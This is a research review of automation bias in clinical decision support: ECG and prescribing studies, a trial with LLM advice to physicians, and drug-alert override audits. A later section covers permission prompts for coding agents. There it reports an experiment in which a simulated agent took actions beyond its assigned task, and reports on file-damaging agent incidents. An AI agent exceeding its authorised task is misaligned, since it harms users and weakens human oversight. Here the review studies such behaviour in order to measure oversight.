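Electrocardiograms offer another test, because the machines commonly print an interpretation beside the trace and a doctor decides whether to accept it. Goddard reduced almost 14,000 search results to 74 relevant studies of decision support in medicine, aviation and other fields. Only four medical studies were similar enough to combine. Each compared participants' errors on cases where the computer was wrong with a control group's errors on the same kind of case.

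Hillson (1995) gave physicians ten written cases with electrocardiograms (ECGs), and half of the physicians also received the computer's reports. Tsai (2003) had 30 physicians interpret ECGs with and without a computer interpretation. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern asked 105 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to read an ECG and choose a treatment. In the fourth study, Sowan (2006) had nurses check drug infusions for children against either computer-generated or handwritten orders. The percentages here are calculated from the counts in Goddard's analysis.

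| Study | Wrong decisions, control group | Wrong decisions, computer group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 70% (40 of 57) | 87% (55 of 63) | 17 points |
| Southern | 26% (25 of 98) | 40% (45 of 112) | 15 points |
| Sowan | 40% (29 of 72) | 53% (38 of 72) | 13 points |
| Tsai | 43% (78 of 180) | 52% (93 of 180) | 8 points |

In Goddard's combined estimate, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 44 per cent). This is a relative increase, not the share of clinicians who followed the advice. When the counts are simply added up, the share of decisions that were wrong rose by 12 points, from 42 to 54 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than this interval, because the analysis treated Tsai's 180 decisions per group as independent although they came from only 30 physicians.

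Wrong advice raised the error rate only slightly in relative terms in Hillson's study, because most physicians who saw no report were also wrong. False alerts in Lyell and colleagues' experiment made the error rate almost nine times as high, because unaided students seldom left out a safe drug.

The wrong interpretations also changed the treatment residents recommended. In Southern's study, 17 of the 56 residents (30 per cent) who saw a wrong interpretation recommended urgent revascularisation, an invasive procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 (10 per cent) who saw no interpretation.

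*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) reports that in Tsai's study, the computer's interpretation raised physicians' accuracy from 53 to 68 per cent when it was right and lowered it from 57 to 48 per cent when it was wrong. The gain of 15 points and the loss of 9 would cancel out if the computer were wrong in 15 ÷ (15 + 9), or about 63 per cent, of cases. This is almost twice the break-even point from the prescribing experiment. The break-even point depends on how much a system's right answers help and how much its wrong answers mislead, and the two studies differed in both.

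*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) also found that correct suggestions improved readers' accuracy on electrocardiograms and incorrect ones substantially reduced it. The readers' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so an evaluator cannot identify the misled readers by asking how sure they are.

### Switching from right to wrong

Goddard found four studies with similar designs in which clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after consulting a system. In the study with the 6 per cent rate, Friedman (1999), clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 12 per cent of cases, so the system produced a net gain of 6 percentage points.

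These percentages look small next to the follow rates in seeded-error studies, partly because they are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was right. Goddard's own experiment is an example. She gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each, with wrong advice in 30 per cent of them. The doctors were right in 50.4 per cent of cases before the advice and 58.3 per cent after it. They switched from wrong to right in 13.1 per cent of all 520 cases and from right to wrong in 5.2 per cent.

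The harmful switches probably all followed wrong advice. If so, they occurred in about 17 per cent of the cases with wrong advice (5.2 ÷ 30). The first answer would have been right in only about half of those cases, and only a right answer can be changed to a wrong one. Among the cases with a right first answer, the rate of over-reliance was roughly 34 per cent. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as 5, 17 or 34 per cent, so studies can be compared only if they all use the same denominator.

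### Wrong readings in ordinary practice

Lindow and colleagues studied errors that software made on real patients. From primary care in one Swedish region, they collected 988 electrocardiograms that the software had labelled as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two heart rhythm disorders. Experts reread the traces and found that 89 of the labels (9 per cent) were wrong. Patient records showed the physician's interpretation in 77 of these cases. The physicians had accepted the wrong label in 36 of the 77 (47 per cent) and corrected it in the other 41.

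Twelve patients started blood thinners they did not need. Their records showed no major bleeding, but that does not mean the error was safe. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year of treatment. At that rate, twelve patients treated for a full year would be expected to have about 0.3 to 0.5 major bleeds in total, so measuring this harm would require a far larger study.

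The study had no comparison group working without advice, so some of the 36 physicians might have misread the trace even without the software. It also looked only for false diagnoses, so it would not have found patients whose disease the software missed. Its main advantage is that researchers did not plant the errors, and the physicians were treating their own patients.

Lindow and colleagues cite two hospital studies with lower acceptance rates, 24 and 15 per cent. The Swedish physicians were generalists, who may be less practised at reading traces. In nine cases they asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time, so access to a second opinion may explain some of the difference between settings. But needless treatment may not be much rarer where acceptance is lower. *Black Box Warning* cites a study where clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong readings, and puts needless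 treatment there at 10 per cent, compared with 13 per cent (12 of 89 patients) in Sweden.

### Chatbot advice and trained physicians

A chatbot can give a long argument for its diagnosis, unlike an electrocardiogram machine, which prints a short label. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether physicians trained to use language models could resist the models' errors. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

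The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Without knowing which group each participant was in, three physicians scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

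Physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given recommendations containing errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

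The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because the score also covers the three cases whose recommendations had no inserted errors. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases where they appeared, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Participants who ignored the model would further reduce the measured effect. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it.

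However, part of the difference may come from losing the help of correct advice rather than from being misled. The trial couldn't separate the two because it had no arm without advice. A separate trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, suggests the effect of losing help could be small. Fifty attending and resident physicians scored a median of 76 per cent on difficult cases with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, and 74 per cent without it, even though the model alone scored 92 per cent. If good advice helps physicians so little, most of the loss among Qazi and colleagues' physicians came from being misled. But the two trials used different cases and models, and Goh and colleagues' result is compatible with a benefit of up to 8 points.

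The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong recommendations. It does not show whether the training helped, hurt or made no difference, because all the participants had received it.

### Would a colleague mislead as much?

In reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians in the same way. If they are right, the result may apply to advice in general, and calling it automation bias would wrongly attribute an ordinary human weakness to the use of AI. The trial cannot settle the question because all the advice came from ChatGPT.

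The missing comparison is an arm in which physicians receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believe a colleague wrote them. If they made as many errors as physicians who thought the advice came from AI, the objection would be right that the source made no difference. Comparing both arms with a no-advice arm would then show how much harm the wrong recommendations did.

Experiments of this kind already exist, and they support the objection. In one that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people used a numerical prediction to make decisions about teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they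 believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. In the third study, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to follow it if they believed it came from an algorithm.

But identical wording removes some of the ways real colleagues and AI systems may differ. A colleague might hesitate, give a shorter answer or admit to not knowing. To find out which adviser is more dangerous in practice, researchers would also need an arm in which colleagues advise on the cases in their own words and make their own errors.

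Two sources can cause different amounts of harm even if people follow their wrong advice equally often, because harm also depends on how often each source is wrong and how often people ask it questions. Suppose that colleagues are wrong in 10 per cent of answers and an AI system in 5 per cent, and that people follow wrong advice from both equally often. The AI then causes half as much harm per question. If its convenience leads people to ask it four times as many questions, it causes twice as much harm in total, although its right answers to the extra questions may also prevent errors.

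### Applying the results elsewhere

The experiments give good evidence that wrong advice can make clinicians perform worse than they would alone, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in any particular clinic. Lyell and colleagues warn that their experiment cannot establish the size of the effect in practice, because it used students with little prescribing experience and mistakes on invented patients had no consequences. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, so the experiments could overstate the rate. They could also understate it, because participants know someone is watching and may check more than they would near the end of a long shift.

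The seeded error rates are another obstacle. Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than radiologists would see from systems in clinical use. But some deployed systems perform very badly. A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. An experiment with many errors might be a reasonable guide to how people respond to a system like that.

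AI advice can also have a large net benefit even if clinicians sometimes follow it when it is wrong. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI did not mark them, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, and the researchers concluded that AI support was no worse by this measure. The radiologists may still have missed some cancers that they would have caught without AI, but its help with other cases made up for those misses.

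An evaluator estimating harm at a new site should therefore measure the system's error rate there and treat the follow rate as unknown until there are local data. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. Clinicians would follow 3 of the wrong ones at the 15 per cent acceptance rate from one of the hospital studies of electrocardiograms, and about 17 at the 87 per cent rate from Hillson's experiment. The rate for engineers deciding whether to run a command that an agent recommends may fall outside this range, because none of these studies tested engineers.

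## Reading override rates in hospital records

Hospitals already have some local data in the logs of their prescribing systems. Anyone with access to a log can quickly calculate an override rate, but judging whether the overrides were sensible takes much longer because someone has to read the patients' charts.

### What the log contains

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. These alerts warn that two drugs could harm the patient in combination. To override one, the doctor picked a reason from a short list, such as "Will monitor as recommended" or "Patient has already tolerated combination". The researchers could later download the names of both drugs, the date, the practice, details of the patient and prescriber, and the stated reason.

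Doctors could override only the middle of three alert levels. The most serious alerts forced them to stop one of the drugs, and the least serious didn't interrupt them. An override rate therefore depends on which alerts a hospital allows doctors to override. A hospital could lower its rate by making its most frequently overridden alerts impossible to override, even if nobody's judgement improved.

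The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are often unreliable. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 3.1 million interaction alerts from ten US sites. Clinicians overrode 91 per cent of them and gave a reason for 71 per cent of the overrides. Across the sites, clinicians could choose from 177 reasons, half of which had nothing to do with drug interactions (one was "patient is NOT pregnant"). They chose these irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times. In another 12,000 cases, they overrode the alert but gave a reason consistent with following it, such as that they would stop the other drug. These cases appear in the log as overrides even if the clinician then did what the alert recommended.

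Typed explanations for overrides can be rare and uninformative. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that doctors at two Saudi hospitals had overridden 95 per cent of 4.4 million alerts. The doctors typed an explanation for fewer than one in 200 overrides, and about two-thirds of those explanations were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

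Even if honest, the reason a clinician gives for an override doesn't show whether the alert was right for that patient or what the clinician did next. Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 overrides that the reviewers considered acceptable and in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient. The doctor did so in only 43 (36 per cent).

### Override rates and appropriateness across studies

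Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 per cent, for alerts about drug doses in patients with poor kidney function, to 100 per cent, for severe allergy alerts in outpatients.

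The review's abstract and its table of results give different ranges for some alert types. For allergy alerts, the abstract gives 63.4 to 100 per cent and the table gives 83 to 100. For interaction alerts, the abstract gives 0 to 95 per cent and the table gives 0 to 84. The table does include 63.4 and 95, but as override rates, so Poly and colleagues may have taken them from the wrong column. The ranges below come from the individual studies in the table.

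| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Older patients | 14–57% |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% |

A higher override rate can accompany better decisions. In one intensive-care study in the review, clinicians overrode 97 per cent of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 88 per cent of those overrides appropriate. In a study of outpatients, clinicians overrode 78 per cent of kidney alerts, but reviewers judged 12 per cent of those overrides appropriate. That is about 12 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts in intensive care and 69 per 100 among outpatients.

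### How reviewers judge an override

The reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, read the patient's chart and compare the override with criteria that the research team has written for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier studies. For instance, overriding an allergy alert might be appropriate if the patient has since taken the drug safely. Often two reviewers judge the same case independently and then discuss any disagreement.

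Researchers measure how well reviewers agree with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. Suppose each reviewer judges 80 per cent of overrides appropriate. They would agree on 68 per cent of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 92 per cent, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. Poly and colleagues found values from 0.79 to 0.97, which is very good. Alsaidan and colleagues' two reviewers reached 0.71 in a pilot.

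Reviewers can agree and still use a poor standard. Slight and colleagues judged 338 of 496 overrides (68 per cent) appropriate on a first screening. The doctor had carried out the intended action in only 214 of those 338 cases, so if the reviewers had also required the action, they would have judged 43 per cent of the 496 overrides appropriate. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so neither figure applies to doctors in general.

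Reviewers also need to judge separately whether an alert followed the software's rules and whether the doctor was right to override it for that patient. Alsaidan and colleagues did this for 307 overridden alerts. They found that 246 of the alerts had followed the rules and 244 of the overrides were appropriate, so at least 183 alerts followed the rules and were still appropriately overridden. An evaluator who assumed that every alert that followed the rules gave the right advice would count those overrides as mistakes.

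### From an override to an injury

Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, also looked for injuries. At an academic health centre with a new prescribing system, clinicians overrode 15,318 of 16,011 high-priority interaction alerts (95.7 per cent) in a year. The researchers reviewed all 193 overrides of the most severe alerts and a sample of 371 others. They judged 45.4 per cent of the 564 appropriate. The share was 0.5 per cent (one override) for the most severe alerts and 68.7 per cent for the others.

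It is easy to misread the figure of 45.4 per cent as the share of all overrides that were appropriate, and AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study presents it that way. The most severe alerts made up 34 per cent of the overrides reviewed but only 1.3 per cent of all overrides. Weighting the two groups by their actual numbers gives a much higher estimate:

(193 × 0.005 + 15,125 × 0.687) ÷ 15,318 = 0.68

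The 68 per cent estimate is rough because the researchers drew the 371 from several groups of alerts, and each group may need its own weight.

To link overrides to injuries, the researchers first checked whether the patient had received the drug, which happened after 423 of the 564 overrides. They then searched those patients' charts for adverse drug events and found 29. That is 5.1 per 100 overrides, or 6.9 per 100 if only the 423 are counted. Among the 423, the rate was 9.4 per cent after inappropriate overrides and 4.3 per cent after appropriate ones, or about 20 injuries compared with 9.

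Few studies of overrides have looked at injuries. Poly and colleagues found only five, including one in intensive care with 16.5 actual or possible injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. This difference suggests that the reviewers who judged the overrides picked out riskier decisions, though the injuries after appropriate overrides show that a reasonable decision can still end badly. The difference doesn't show how many injuries the clinicians would have prevented by following the alerts, because patients whose doctors made inappropriate overrides may have been sicker to begin with, and some would have been injured anyway.

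### Tracing wrong alerts that clinicians followed

Indirect harm from alerts occurs when clinicians accept them, but hospitals seldom trace accepted alerts. Clinicians accepted 693 alerts in Edrees and colleagues' study and almost 10,000 in the practices Slight and colleagues studied, but both teams reviewed only overrides.

To trace this harm, reviewers would sample accepted alerts and judge from the chart whether each was wrong for that patient. They would then need to find out what the patient received instead, and whether the replacement or the lack of the original drug harmed the patient. This last step is harder than finding an injury from a drug, where the chart shows the dose and the time. If a false allergy alert leads a doctor to cancel an antibiotic, there is no dose on the chart, and the infection may get worse in a way that looks like the ordinary course of the illness.

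Researchers could compare patients whose doctors accepted a wrong alert with patients whose doctors overrode the same kind of alert and gave the drug. The two groups would have to be similar in other ways, since doctors may be more willing to override an alert when the patient badly needs the drug. This comparison would not be possible within a single hospital for alerts that nobody can override. Those alerts should be reviewed separately, because doctors have to follow them even when they are wrong.

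### What a high override rate can mean

Clinicians may override most alerts because they recognize that the alerts are poor, or because they are tired of alerts and dismiss them without reading. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a system in which users overrode every kidney alert, and treats the high override rate as proof that the alerts needed a redesign. The rate alone can't prove that, because it would be the same if users had stopped reading good alerts.

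Chart review can separate these explanations only if reviewers also look at accepted alerts. Suppose three hospitals each have 1,000 alerts and an override rate of 90 per cent.

| | Poor alerts, tired users | Poor alerts, attentive users | Good alerts, tired users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts overridden | 765 of 850 | 840 of 850 | 270 of 300 |
| Right alerts overridden | 135 of 150 | 60 of 150 | 630 of 700 |
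| Overrides that were appropriate | 85% | 93% | 30% |
| Accepted alerts that were right | 15% | 90% | 70% |

A review of overrides would identify the hospital with good alerts and tired users, where only 30 per cent of overrides were appropriate, but it would barely distinguish the other two hospitals. If most alerts are wrong, users who dismiss 90 per cent of them at random will mostly be right, so a high share of appropriate overrides is not evidence of good judgement. The difference is clear in the accepted alerts, where the tired users followed 85 wrong ones and the attentive users only 10.

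By reading the charts for a random sample of 300 overrides, reviewers can estimate the share that were appropriate to within about 6 percentage points. They can do the same for accepted alerts with a sample of similar size.

Hospitals with similar override rates can get very different results when the overrides are reviewed. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed. In Edrees and colleagues' study, prescribers overrode a similar share of the most severe alerts, 87.3 per cent, but reviewers accepted only one override in 193. The two reviews applied different standards, since a pharmacist may let pass a decision that a researcher would mark as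 inappropriate. But the teaching hospital's system also raised many false alarms, partly because it ignored details about the patient, such as heart measurements.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Coding agents raise a similar problem when they ask for permission to run a command or change a file. Any damage the command does is direct harm, but the user approves or refuses the request much as they would follow or override advice.

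Users approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, put the share at 93 per cent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company argues that the 97 per cent rate suggests many users approve by reflex, and points out that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. But plans may need changing more often than commands do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes more cautiously that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than from growing trust.

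Readers can infer little about safety from the approval rate, as with an override rate, unless they know how many requests users should have refused. If users refuse 300 of 10,000 requests, the approval rate is 97 per cent whether those refusals include every dangerous request or none.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment in which the number of actions that should be refused was known. People without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task they had given it. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94 per cent of the necessary ones and 40 per cent of the others. Their overall approval rate was about 73 per cent, while someone who made no mistakes would have approved 61 per cent. Although the difference was only 12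 points, participants approved an average of almost three unauthorised actions each. Not all of these would do harm. Most participants allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, while only a fifth let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Anthropic used a seeded error to measure how people respond to dangerous requests. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 refused it (13.6 per cent), so the follow rate was 86.4 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

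The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its automated check was better than manual approval. Even so, the experiment is much more informative than the 97 per cent figure, because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

Companies could audit real approvals as hospitals audit overrides, by asking engineers to judge a sample of past requests. Dangerous requests are rare, so a simple random sample would often miss them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. It would be better to review every request of the riskiest kinds, such as requests to delete data, and a sample of the rest. Companies could then weight the results by the number of requests in each group, as with Edrees and colleagues'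 two groups of alerts.

Such an audit needs records that many developers don't keep. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20 per cent reported logging or auditing the agents' actions. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. An audit of the finished code would therefore not show how carefully developers had checked the actions.

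The log would also have to show what each command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user approved actions automatically, so there was no individual decision to assess. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain any code. An auditor who saw only that prompt could not tell whether the user should have refused it.

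## What makes people override advice

Making people override advice more often is easy and can increase harm. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and an on-screen warning raises the override rate by 10 percentage points for right and wrong advice alike. Users catch 10 more errors but reject 90 more correct recommendations. A change is a clear gain only if people override more wrong advice and no more right advice. Hospital logs rarely record which advice was right, so for many factors researchers know whether people override more often but not whether they get better at telling wrong advice from right.

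### Volume and repetition

Many clinicians and researchers blame high override rates on *alert fatigue*. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) quotes a definition of it as declining responsiveness to a type of alert that a physician sees repeatedly. But *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) points out that the term covers two mechanisms. One is overload, where clinicians get more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort. The other is desensitisation, where even a good alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. Overload calls for fewer alerts, while desensitisation calls for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

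Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder, so a clinician who accepted 20 per cent of reminders would accept 14 per cent with one more per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

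Workload made no difference, whether the researchers counted patients or visits. This fits Lyell and colleagues' experiment, in which interruptions and longer scenarios had no effect on automation bias. However, a yearly count of visits doesn't measure how rushed a clinician was when a particular alert appeared.

The researchers found little sign of desensitisation. Of the six new reminders they could follow over time, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

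Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether the reminders were right, but they cite a chart review in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. A high volume of alerts therefore seems to make clinicians reject correct advice, although other studies found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

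Repetition is harder to judge, because a clinician may already have considered a repeated alert and rejected it for good reason. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) analysed 233,537 alerts from three US states. The odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were 97 per cent lower if the patient had taken the drug before. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), Cho, Slight and colleagues reviewed overrides of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. For physicians and nurse practitioners combined, they judged 36 per cent of overrides for renewed prescriptions appropriate, but only 5 per cent of those for new ones.

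Even for renewals, almost two-thirds of the overrides were mistakes. Repeating the alert seldom corrects such a mistake. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9 per cent of its repeats.

### False alarms and severity labels

Légat and colleagues found that studies consistently reported low specificity in drug allergy alerts, meaning that the alerts often appear where there is no danger. The software often warns about whole classes of related drugs, and patients' allergy lists include ordinary side effects as well as true allergies. Physicians are more likely to accept an alert that they rarely see, or that names the exact drug on the patient's list.

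Low specificity leads people to override wrong alerts and can also make them miss correct ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitors, found that staff who faced many false alarms came to ignore alarms, including some that could indicate real deterioration. Some staff switched the alarms off. Timing can have a similar effect. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason.

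Removing poor alerts is the obvious remedy, but it can lower the override rate even if people respond to the remaining alerts as they did before. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode. They would then override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86 per cent, without responding differently to any of them. To find out whether people pay more attention to correct alerts, researchers would have to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the change.

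Labelling an alert as severe has only a small effect on whether clinicians accept it. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, clinicians accepted 10.4 per cent of high-severity interaction alerts, 7.3 per cent of moderate ones and 7.1 per cent of low ones. Within the high-severity group, acceptance ranged from 2.2 to 43.1 per cent depending on the drugs involved, so clinicians' decisions depended far more on the drugs than on the label. One reason may be that the system applied its top label too often, since high-severity interactions made up 61.6 per cent of alerts.

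### Experience, specialty and the patient's condition

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, found that senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than junior doctors, although people often assume that senior doctors override more because they already know the information in them. The study examined 102,887 alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul, where doctors overrode 63.8 per cent. The alerts appeared as a line of text within the order and did not interrupt the doctor, so doctors may not have read some of the alerts they overrode.

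The researchers calculated adjusted odds ratios, which compare the odds of an override between groups after allowing for other factors. A ratio below 1 means lower odds than in the reference group.

| Group | Override rate | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 64.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Fellows | 61.1% | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) |
| Senior faculty | 55.9% | 0.73 (0.66–0.81) |
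| Patient severity 1 (most severe) | 57.1% | 0.82 (0.74–0.91) |
| Patient severity 2 | 60.3% | 0.89 (0.85–0.94) |
| Patient severity 3 | 62.4% | 1 (reference) |
| Patient severity 4 | 65.7% | 1.07 (1.04–1.10) |
| Patient severity 5 (least severe) | 68.6% | 1.23 (1.15–1.32) |

These differences are modest. An odds ratio of 0.73 would reduce an override rate of 64 per cent to about 57 per cent. The patient's complaint sometimes mattered more. Doctors overrode 86 per cent of alerts for patients with cuts, perhaps because they treat cuts with a few familiar drugs.

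Yoo and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, so their results have more than one explanation. Doctors may take more care over very sick patients, or the alerts for those patients may be right more often. Senior doctors may respond to alerts more sensibly, or they may order different drugs and therefore get better alerts.

The benefit of experience is clearer in experiments where researchers know which advice is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, which Sánchez describes, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones and were about as accurate when the suggestions were right.

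A habit of overriding is much less useful than experience. Cho and colleagues compared the 25 prescribers who overrode kidney alerts most often with others who did so less often. The frequent overriders rejected 95 per cent of their alerts, and reviewers judged 28.4 per cent of those overrides appropriate. The others rejected 79 per cent, and reviewers judged 31.6 per cent of those overrides appropriate. For every 100 alerts, the frequent overriders therefore made about 2 more appropriate overrides than the others and about 14 more inappropriate ones. These figures are rough because the reviewers read only 289 charts.

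A clinician's specialty seems to matter little. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found no significant differences between specialties, and Yoo and colleagues found only small ones. Profession may matter more. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, though they still accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them.

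### Trust that outcomes fail to correct

Physicians might learn when to distrust an AI system by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians could discover this because they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

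In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

Each physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive than of the 30 labelled "highly sensitive". Treatment would have raised each of those ten patients' chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the difference amounts to about five recoveries per physician. The experiment had no group without labels, so this estimate assumes that physicians would have treated unlabelled patients as often as the "highly sensitive" ones.

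Following the advice also made it look correct. Because the physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65 per cent of that group would recover, compared with 48 per cent of the others. A physician who compared recoveries by label, without allowing for who got the drug, would conclude that the AI was right. Similarly, an engineer who always runs the commands an agent recommends never sees what would have happened otherwise.

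But this can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was 0.

In the first experiment, the researchers also asked physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how closely the physicians followed the labels, so a questionnaire about trust would not have identified those most at risk.

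Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and many may have assumed that someone had validated the system. The experiments also had no group that received labels from a human, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The results still suggest that feedback on outcomes protects people only weakly against wrong advice when they know little about the subject.

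### Explanations

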